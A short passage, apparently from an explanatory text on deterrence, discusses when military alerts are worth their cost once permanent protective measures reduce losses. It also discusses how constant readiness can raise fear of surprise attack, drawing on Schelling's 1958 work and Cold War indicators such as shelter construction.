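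If permanent measures such as dispersed fuel stocks and spare runways reduced the loss from 1,000 to 400, an alert would be worthwhile only when the probability of attack was above 0.25%. The defender could then save its alerts for stronger evidence than a routine build-up. Whether this is cheaper depends on the cost of the permanent measures, which the country must pay every year even if nobody ever attacks. Taiwan's readiness drills are a compromise, since each alert also serves as training.

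Constant readiness can also frighten the other side. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational opponents could raise the risk of war because each feared an attack partly because the other feared one. Troops that can deploy within hours may look as if they are about to attack. Protective measures such as shelters are less threatening because they mainly help a country survive, but they can still cause suspicion. Shelter construction was on the American list of Cold War indicators.
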